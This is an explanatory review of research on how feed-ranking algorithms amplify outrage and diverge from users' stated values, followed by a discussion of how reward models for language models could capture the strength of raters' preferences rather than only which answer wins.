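In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether the likes ordinary users get change how much outrage they express. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about an airline dragging a passenger off a plane. To identify tweets that expressed moral outrage, they used a classifier trained on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets.

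The researchers then asked whether users expressed more outrage after their outraged tweets got more likes and shares. They adjusted for how much each person tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week and how much feedback their other tweets got. When likes and shares for outrage doubled, say from five per tweet to ten, outrage rose by 2 to 3% on the next day the user tweeted, or about one extra outraged tweet for someone who would otherwise have posted 40.

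The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers rewarded. It was also smaller for people in politically extreme networks, who expressed more outrage to begin with. They may have picked up the habit by reading other people's tweets, or angry people may choose to follow extreme accounts. An observational study can't separate the two explanations.

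Two experiments with 120 people each avoided this problem. In the first, participants scrolled through a made-up feed in which either three quarters of the tweets expressed outrage or none did. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice got. Outraged tweets got more on average. On the first choice, before anyone had received any likes, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by about five to one. Over the 30 choices, both groups learned to pick outraged tweets more often.

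Participants had an incentive to collect as many likes as they could, so the experiment shows that people can learn from likes which tweets to post, but not how much they care about likes in everyday life. In the second experiment, people who earned more likes for neutral tweets learned to post those instead, so likes don't necessarily encourage outrage. On a real platform they often do, because outraged posts tend to get more likes. The ranking formula affects how many likes a post gets by changing how many people see it.

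Later evidence supports parts of this account. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) had found that moral and emotional language helps posts spread. A preregistered replication and meta-analysis in 2025, also led by Brady, confirmed this and put the increase at about 13%. It did not test whether people learn to write more of these posts.

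*Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) examines a different cause of extreme posts, the lack of negative feedback. In its simulations, users expressed more extreme opinions when they could see only positive reactions than when they could also see negative ones. Twitter data and experiments supported the model's main assumptions. Facebook's angry reaction could have supplied some of the missing negative feedback, since users disliked receiving it. But until autumn 2020, Facebook also showed posts to more people when they drew angry reactions.

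### Readers see more anger than writers report

The classifier in the 2021 study detected outrage expressed in text, which may differ from what the writer felt. In the 2023 study by Brady and colleagues, readers overestimated the outrage of people tweeting about politics by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The overestimate was nearly the same in three groups of 110, 190 and 350 readers, who judged tweets by a total of 333 writers.

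People who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, but the correlation was only about 0.2. The people who wrote the tweets were volunteers who accepted direct messages from strangers and answered a researcher within minutes of tweeting. They may have been calmer than those who didn't reply, and some may have played down their anger when asked about it.

The team then built two feeds whose writers had reported equal outrage. One contained tweets whose outrage earlier readers had greatly overestimated, and the other contained tweets they had judged more accurately. The researchers assigned 600 people to one feed or the other, and those who saw the first thought the network as a whole was angrier. This was almost inevitable, since the researchers had chosen tweets that looked angrier to readers. More interestingly, in a further experiment the first feed also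 made people think that outrage was more acceptable in the network and that its members were more extreme and more hostile to the other side. Carriere reproduced these effects too, but from the original data, so a new sample could still give different results.

Because readers overestimated outrage but not happiness, a system trained on readers' ratings of intensity will favour angry people. Suppose one person is outraged about a new policy and another is happy about it, and both rate their feelings at 4 out of 7. Readers would rate the outrage at about 4.6 and the happiness at about 4. If the system weights people by readers' ratings, the outraged person gets about 15% more influence than the happy one.

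## What Twitter and X users reply to and what they value

Facebook could tell from an angry-face reaction that a post had angered someone, but not whether that person wanted to see more posts like it. Two teams of outside researchers have since asked users of Twitter, renamed X in 2023, what they want or value, and compared their answers with what the site showed them.

### Ten tweets from each feed

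*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

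The chronological tweets show what people would see because of the accounts they chose to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets however Twitter ranks them. The ranking might also pick out the angriest tweets from those accounts, and the last survey question tests whether she would have chosen those tweets herself.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
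|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46% attacked the author's political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Tweets from the ranked feed also left readers feeling worse about the other political side. They made readers slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to improve readers' moods, since Twitter tests its ranking partly on whether users come back.

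Twitter's ranked feed did slightly better than the chronological feed at showing people tweets they wanted, except for political tweets, where it did worse. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so a designer who looked only at time spent would have missed the problem with political tweets.

The effect on political tweets is modest, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. But the comparison may understate the ranking's effect over several years. People follow accounts they found through the ranking and learn to write what gets likes, so the ranking partly shapes the chronological feed too.

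### A feed built from users' answers

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. This feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political groups than Twitter's ranking.

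Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Twitter's ranking had shown people more of these than the chronological feed did, 16% of political tweets compared with 11%. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer in the new feed, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers felt no better about the other side after seeing the new feed than after seeing Twitter's ranking.

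Asking people to reflect may not remove their biases. Earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this effect. Milli and colleagues found the reverse for politics. They suggest that favouring one's own party may be partly a deliberate choice, in which case a system that follows people's considered preferences will reproduce their partisanship.

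The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated the effect. Twitter's ranking had chosen half of them, so participants had few chances to ask for a civil tweet from an opponent. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers broke ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. The selected tweets scored just as high on the users' own ratings.

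### Nineteen values and a few replies

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their values instead of about individual posts. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed, so the researchers could see which of those posts X was more likely to promote to "For You", its main ranked feed.

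They compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with rankings based on the posts. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. For the values X promoted, the correlation was −0.15.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
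|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

X tended to promote posts about obeying rules, tradition and the security of society, and to demote posts about caring, dependability and concern for people in general. In a second study, the figure for Democrats was again about −0.20, but the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. The evidence for a gap between the parties is therefore stronger than the evidence that X works against Republicans' values. Users hardly noticed the problem, since Democrats and Republicans both gave answers that correlated positively with their own values when asked which values X promoted, though the correlation was only just positive for Democrats.

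Likes and reposts went to posts that matched people's values, so they can't explain why X promoted posts that didn't. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain it. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If each reply counted for 27 points and every other interaction for one, replies would supply about two thirds of the total. If a Democrat replies to a post that offends her, X predicts that she will reply to similar posts and shows her more of them, and she replies again.

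There is little direct evidence for this loop. The researchers recorded 961 labelled interactions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. If anything, Republicans' replies went to posts that fitted their values. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the finding when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since that isn't true of likes or reposts, which are much more common than replies. The party difference also has another possible explanation. The most popular posts across X fitted Republicans' values better, so a ranking that favours popular posts might serve Democrats worse even if they never replied to anything. Epstein and colleagues say the loop still needs an experimental test.

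People may want to see posts that clash with their values. Someone who values tolerance, for example, may want to know what an intolerant politician said this morning. Milli and colleagues, unlike Epstein and colleagues, asked about this directly, which is one reason to read the two studies together.

### X's former head of product replies

The best support for the theory about replies came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. After the study appeared in August 2026, he posted that its account of the ranking was "no longer true". According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger. X had known that angry replies led people to see more ragebait, so in July it multiplied the weight of a predicted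 reply by 15 when the post came from a friend. Bier said this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

Suppose you have a 10% chance of replying to a stranger's provocation and a 2% chance of replying to a friend's holiday photo. With equal weights, the provocation gets five times as many points for replies as the photo, but with the new weight the photo gets three times as many as the provocation. X still counts a reply as a sign of interest, but it now also considers who is replying to whom, as Facebook's formula did in 2018.

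Bier's post gave no data for the claimed reduction, and X did not respond to 404 Media's questions. Bier had a product to defend, but no obvious reason to invent the admission that angry replies were contributing to the problem. When X announced the change in July, Bier also said that the reply section felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. *twitter thoughts for you* describes one user's check of a single feed after the change, which found that followed accounts supplied 37% of the first 300 items, up from 27%. This suggests that the feed changed, but it isn't evidence that the feed became less angry.

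### When a longer session is worth less

X discovered that replies were misleading because some of its staff looked at what people were replying to. The problem is harder to detect for a platform that measures only how long people stay. Kleinberg and colleagues analyzed this case mathematically, using their model of a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self.

The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item, but gives up W, the value of what else she could have done with the time. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. The item also hooks the impulsive self with probability p, and the impulsive self then moves on to the next item regardless of what the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

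Her session has two parts. She first sees the items she wants, which number 1/(1 − q) on average. She then overstays until an item fails to hook her, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs her W. If she chooses to visit at all, this gives

$$\text{expected length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The platform can make items more moreish, which raises p, or find content that interests her for longer, which raises q.

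| Content | p | q | Items seen | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the last two rows, though one user has gained ten units and the other has gained nothing. If p rises any further, the second user's reflective self expects to lose by visiting, so she stays away. The platform's numbers would improve steadily until she quit, giving no warning that she was about to leave.

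Moreish content isn't always bad, because content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 2 + p. Her net value then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p rises to 0.55. Beyond that, the loss from overstaying grows faster than the enjoyment, and her net value falls to zero when p is about 0.9. A platform that kept lengthening sessions would therefore help her at first, but would reduce her net value once p passed 0.55.

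Engagement can mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching when one short video would have taught her the same thing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while giving her less value per item. When none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising value.

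The model doesn't fit replies perfectly. Someone who argues with strangers on principle may endorse every reply she writes, so her replies don't come from an impulsive self. She may still not want a feed full of things to argue with.

### Letting users set the weights

A platform could also ask users which values they want and rank posts accordingly. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that does this with Schwartz's 19 values. A language model gives each post a score from 0 to 6 for each value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The post's total is

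$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k s_k$$

where w_k is the user's weight for value k and s_k is the post's score for it. Suppose a user sets caring at 1, dominance at −0.5 and everything else at 0. A post about neighbours helping after a flood might score 5 for caring and 0 for dominance, for a total of 5. A clip of a senator humiliating a reporter might score 0 and 6, for a total of −3. However many furious replies the clip attracts, it goes to the bottom of her feed.

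*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested whether people could recognise when their X feed had been reordered by values. Participants saw their feed in its usual order and in the new order, without labels, and had to say which was which. In the first experiment, 141 people compared feeds ranked by a single value and were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people used sliders to set how much weight each value got. They were right 73% of the time when they had used one slider, but only 62% when they had used several. The new order was almost unrelated to X's own, with an average correlation of 0.06.

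People can find a feed recognisable but not enjoy it or want to keep using it. The young adults in Kim and colleagues' study found the feeds they built satisfying. They put trustworthiness and diversity first but kept some posts for entertainment and personal relevance, so asking people what they value needn't produce a feed of only serious articles. The researchers had them choose for an imaginary user so that they would worry less about looking good. But people may choose a more serious feed for someone else than they would want themselves, just as they often recommend a healthier diet than they follow.

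### Too few answers

Few people would use the sliders. The researcher Jonathan Stray told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that only 1 or 2% of users adjust the controls that platforms already offer. Surveys reach more people, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that the answers are noisy and frequent interruptions annoy users. A person who sees hundreds of posts a day will rate a handful at most.

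Platforms train a model to predict how each user would answer a survey about a post, just as they predict whether she will click on it. They also use signals that are easier to collect. Facebook and Instagram put a small X on each post that removes it from the feed, and Stray says that people use it much more than other controls and that its use correlates strongly with what they would say in a survey. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a method that needs far fewer survey answers than ranking every post by survey. A platform could ask a small sample of users how worthwhile their session was, then check whether longer sessions were rated higher. If ratings rise with length and then fall, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming, and the platform should rely less on engagement.

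WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better* describes a plan by academics and Meta employees to go further and rank Facebook's feed by people's experiences over several months. For three months, volunteers would repeatedly answer questions about, for example, whether they had spent time with friends or got good advice. The researchers would model how the answers depended on what had been in each person's feed, then repeat the experiment with content chosen to improve those answers. Meta was helping to pay for the work but had agreed not to block publication except over legitimate privacy and confidentiality concerns. The article appeared before the experiment had begun.

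Users' survey answers may barely change when ranking changes. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Facebook's move to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by just 0.5%. Broad measures such as well-being typically shift by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Ranking may matter less to people's lives than its critics think, or a question about life in general may be too broad to reflect the effect of a better feed. Either way, a model would need answers from a great many volunteers to learn which posts help.

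Whether people keep coming back is easier to measure. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that when YouTube gave lower scores to videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than a comparison group's after three months. When Facebook cut irrelevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher after a year. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, which could explain both results. But that self returns as long as a visit has any value to it, so retention can't show how much it values the feed.

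### Flattering answers and agreeable feeds

People may claim nobler values than they hold. If X users exaggerate how much they value caring, part of the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found comes from the survey rather than the ranking. The accounts people followed and the posts they liked did match their answers, which suggests that they weren't only trying to look good. This isn't conclusive, because the answers matched reposts best, and people also repost things to impress their followers. Sliders have an advantage over questionnaires here because a user who exaggerates her values gets a feed she doesn't want.

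The feed also influences the opinions users state. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. If a platform asks users what they want after years of ranked feeds, those feeds will have influenced their answers.

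The worry about echo chambers is harder to answer because of what Milli and colleagues found when they ranked tweets by stated preference. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which everything matches the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", but guessed that many people want to see a range of views. The young adults in Kim and colleagues' study said they wanted a range, though they were choosing for somebody else.

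A designer can instead promote posts that appeal to both sides, whether or not users ask for them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings of this general type on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 people to one of these rankings or to their usual feeds for six months around the 2024 American election. One ranking replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, and another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

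Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent about 20 seconds more a day on X and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit. They also reported more negative experiences on social media. The effects were small, and the browser extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones. But if the effects are real, a feed can make its users less hostile to each other while slightly worsening their experience, and a platform that ranked only by users' reports of their experience would have rejected the new rankings.

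## Asking raters how much better one answer is

Language model developers pay people for their opinions, but usually ask only which of two answers is better. Most developers turn these choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### What the Bradley-Terry model measures

The Bradley-Terry model is the formula for Boltzmann rationality with the rater's consistency, β, set to 1. If answer A beats answer B in a share p of the comparisons, we can work backwards to the gap between their rewards:

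$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

An answer that wins half the time has no advantage, and one that wins 99% of the time leads by 4.6.

The model therefore treats a preference as strong when people choose reliably. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum illustrate why this fails with two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Raters will choose the better answer nearly every time in both pairs, so the model gives correcting the spelling as much weight as avoiding the dangerous advice.

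Inferring how much better an answer is from how often raters prefer it can also put improvements in the wrong order. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 over how frankly a chatbot should talk to a dying patient. The gap in log-odds would be 0.4, less than a tenth of the gap for a spelling correction that raters prefer 99% of the time. This would be true even if raters on both sides cared deeply about the patient and hardly at all about spelling.

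Most datasets don't contain the frequencies, because only one person compares each pair of answers. The reward model has to use choices between similar answers to estimate how often an answer would win. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model, relies on the same formula. Such methods typically use one fixed sensitivity for all the data, which, according to *MixDPO* (2026), assumes that every choice was equally decisive.

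### Two models and two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that replacing Bradley-Terry with a more sophisticated formula would not solve the problem. Suppose two language models differ only in how they answer two prompts. Model 1 gives better medical advice and Model 2 writes a better poem. Two developers agree on which answers are better but disagree about how much each improvement matters.

| | Medical advice | Poem | Model preferred overall |
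|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | Model 1 better by 10 | Model 2 better by 1 | Model 1 |
| Second developer | Model 1 better by 1 | Model 2 better by 10 | Model 2 |

Both developers would produce the same ordinal data, with one win for each model. An algorithm that uses only those data must pick the same model for both developers, so it will disappoint one of them. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers would answer those the same way too.

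The proof assumes that the algorithm has no other information. A developer could add some by deciding that medical prompts count ten times as much as poems, but that would also be a judgement of intensity, made in advance by the developer instead of by raters looking at the answers.

Training forces trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 prompts through a DPO run and found that the model's fit to the raters' choices improved on average but worsened on 27% of the prompts. The training made these trade-offs without information about which prompts mattered more.

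### Putting a price on the better answer

Whitfill and Slocum ask raters for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience rating AI answers, and collected more than 25,000 prices. The raters said naming a price took only about 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. One rater put a value of 6.34 on getting a list of common data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message. A slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13.

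The reward model then learns rewards that minimise

$$\sum_i \left( r(\text{better}_i) - r(\text{worse}_i) - w_i \right)^2$$

where w_i is the price for comparison i. Suppose the model currently has a reward gap of 2 for both a spelling correction priced at 0.1 and a medical correction priced at 6. Bradley-Terry training would push both gaps upwards with equal force. The squared error instead shrinks the gap for spelling and widens the one for medicine.

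To test whether this leads to better choices between models, Whitfill and Slocum set up pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could look at all the differences and say which model was better overall. In 401 trials, a version of DPO trained on prices chose the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, where the version trained on prices was right 44 times and ordinary DPO 16 times. These add up to more than 48 because either choice counted as right when the rater was indifferent. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising, so the true advantage may be smaller.

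They also used the prices to train a small language model, Mistral-7B, and compared it with one trained by ordinary DPO on the same answers.

| How often the model favoured the better answer | Ordinary DPO | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by the raters' prices | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
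| Better answer wins on substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Better answer wins on style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Over all comparisons, the model trained on prices was right about as often as the other model, and neither did much better than a coin toss. The model trained on prices did better when more was at stake and much worse on style, as we would expect if the method works. But the figures have no margins of error, and the lead in the second row ranged from 4 to 28 points depending on how strongly the training kept the model close to its starting point.

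The benefit was clearer when the researchers replaced the raters with a simulation that always gave the exact strength of each preference. Training on those numbers raised the average reward of the model's answers by 50% compared with ordinary DPO. Human raters are less exact, and when several judged the same small set of comparisons, they agreed only about 67% of the time.

### Whose preferences the prices measure

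The raters never had to pay the amounts they gave. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that people's hypothetical and real payments are usually not very different, but that evidence comes mostly from goods that are easier to imagine buying than an improvement to an answer, such as a more formal definition of "nuclear family". For the part of the dataset that doesn't involve money, the researchers gave one improvement a value of 1 and asked raters to value the others relative to it, much as a psychologist might give listeners a reference tone.

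Whitfill and Slocum also divided each rater's prices by the standard deviation of that rater's prices. This variance normalisation stops a rater who is rich or likes big numbers from dominating the data. They justify it with a theorem that multiplying all the rewards by the same number doesn't change which model is best. But dividing five people's prices by five different numbers does change how much each person counts. That is harmless if the raters differ only in their private multipliers, as the mock jurors may have done, but if one rater really cares more than the others, it removes that difference.

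Whitfill and Slocum can accept this because they interpret the preference that training should satisfy as the developer's own and use the raters to measure it, so they aren't trying to weigh one person against another. The raters' prices can show that a medical error matters more than a spelling mistake, but not that it matters more to a patient than to a student who is merely curious.

### Learning what "slightly better" means

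Other developers ask raters to choose a label, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", and then must decide how far apart the labels are. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring the gap between the two answers' rewards to be up to three points larger when the rater's preference was strong. The developers of the HelpSteer2 dataset instead multiplied the penalty for a mistake by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the label. Both teams chose these numbers by hand.

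Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the data set the distances. Their model puts cut-offs along the scale of reward gaps, for example at 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A gap between 1.5 and 3 then corresponds to "better", with "slightly better" below it and "significantly better" above. Raters are inconsistent, so for a gap of s the chance that they say "better" is

$$P(\text{better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(3-s)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.5-s)}}$$

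If s is 2, raters choose "better" 35% of the time, "significantly better" 27% and "slightly better" 20%. In the remaining 18% of cases, they call the answers equal or prefer the other one. Training adjusts the rewards and the cut-offs together to make the raters' actual labels as probable as possible.

The distances still depend on an assumption about error, as they do in Bradley-Terry. If raters often waver between "slightly better" and "better", the model places the two close together. It also uses the same cut-offs for everyone, so it can't account for a rater who uses "significantly better" only when the other answer is disastrous.

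On a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, this method made 282 errors and ordinary Bradley-Terry made 433. When it was wrong, it scored the worse answer 0.5 points higher on average, compared with 3.8 for Bradley-Terry. Some of that reduction may just reflect a smaller scale, because the method penalises large cut-offs and so discourages large gaps. Accuracy in predicting raters' labels on new examples is a fairer comparison. This method's predictions were within one step on a seven-step scale 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best of the hand-set methods, even after Afsharrad and colleagues had fitted cut-offs to that method's rewards.

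These results are for reward models built on Llama. With the same data and two other language models, one of the hand-set methods had the highest average score on the standard test. Learned cut-offs seem good at recovering what raters meant by their labels, but this doesn't reliably make a reward model better at choosing answers.

### Fast choices and unanimous ones

Developers could also infer strength from how quickly raters choose, which costs almost nothing to record. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option by a fixed amount. The evidence builds up faster when one option is much better. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the model implies that

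$$r_A - r_B = \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average time}}$$

when we set the required amount of evidence to 1. Without the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

We would need hundreds of choices to tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 6, because raters would almost never choose the worse answer in either case. But they would choose twice as fast when the gap was 6.

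In theory, then, response times can distinguish between preferences that both win nearly every time. But they are unlikely to help with spelling and medicine. A rater can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need several minutes to check whether a dose is safe, so response times would make the spelling mistake look like the more serious problem.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signals of preference strength with their method, ResponseRank, which ranks comparisons by strength. It trains a reward model to put a larger gap between the two answers' scores in higher-ranked comparisons, without assuming how much larger. In simulations where raters chose faster when they cared more, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry to perform equally well.

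They then tried it on a real dataset in which four people had judged each pair of answers. Response times didn't help, perhaps because raters also had to explain their choices, which made the times hard to interpret. Using raters' labels of "clear" or "slight" preference raised the score on a standard test by 0.6 percentage points, which could have been chance. Using agreement among the four raters raised it by 3 points and matched Bradley-Terry's result with about 30% fewer comparisons.

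But agreement is another form of choice frequency, so it has the same flaw. All four raters will agree about a spelling mistake, but they may split evenly on a question that matters a great deal to each of them. The test score also depends on picking the right answer, whatever the size of the gap, so a signal that identifies the most reliable choices could improve the score even if it were unrelated to how much people cared.

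### Ratings with no preference behind them

All these methods assume that raters have preferences to measure, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often don't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many people seemed to be answering without having an opinion. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot, in which case the answer depends on what the question brings to mind.

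Asking the same question twice can reveal both problems. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Four seemed to be confusion or carelessness, and only one looked like a real but unsettled preference.

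One rater gave a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on the day.

The researchers had selected the inconsistent cases, so these numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are. The categories also depend partly on the researchers' assumption that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

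Another test is to ask the same thing in different words. One such test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. In an extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. When two requests meant the same thing, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

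### The harm verdicts that flipped

The figure of 18.6% for flipped harm verdicts seems to come from adding together the changes in two separate comparisons, which makes the problem look larger than it is. According to their appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. If they used all 150 requests, the 17 changes amount to 11%.

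Ordinary data would probably produce fewer flips. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they aimed to take 64% of their requests from the middle of the harm scale, where a few points can change the verdict.

The measure of inconsistency is questionable too. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied in random sets of the same person's scores. But a theme can include both mild and serious requests. Someone who gives a worried parent's question about self-harm a 10 and a request for instructions a 95 will look less consistent than someone who gives every request about it a 95. This could explain why the more consistent raters' scores were 13 points higher on average. The researchers describe the less consistent raters as more permissive, but those raters may just have been paying more attention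 to the differences between requests.

Even if the measure were sound, leaving raters out might remove real differences in values, which Li and colleagues consider a crucial part of the data. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce better reward models.

### Would weighting by strength help?

Designers would make things worse by treating extreme scores as strong feelings. The person who rated a greeting 10 and then 100 would get more influence both times than someone who thought carefully about a difficult political answer and rated it 63.

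Asking for the strength of a preference between two answers is safer. A rater who doesn't care which of two greetings she gets can offer to pay nothing to get one over the other, whereas a forced choice makes her pick one and records it as a win. But she may make up her price on the spot. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the one they rejected, so a rater's price and choice may imply opposite preferences.

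The most direct evidence comes from the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases they had first marked "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (59%). With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers still trained and tested their main model only on the "much better" choices, which amounts to giving weak preferences a weight of zero.

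A rough calculation suggests this is too harsh. Suppose each rater has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it with the same probability each time. That probability would have to be about 85% for "much better" and 71% for "slightly better" to produce those rates of agreement. These correspond to gaps of 1.7 and 0.9 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so strong preferences would deserve about twice the weight of weak ones. HelpSteer2 gave its strongest label three times the weight of its weakest, though its scale had an extra step in between.

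Designers could try to avoid noisy individual ratings by asking people what they value in general, an approach *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined in the PRISM data. People's stated priorities matched the qualities they perceived in answers, but on average had almost no relation to text features meant to represent those qualities. More specific requests were more informative, since people who asked for answers of a certain length tended to reward that length. A designer who wants to know how much someone values short answers should therefore ask about length rather than a general quality such as helpfulness.

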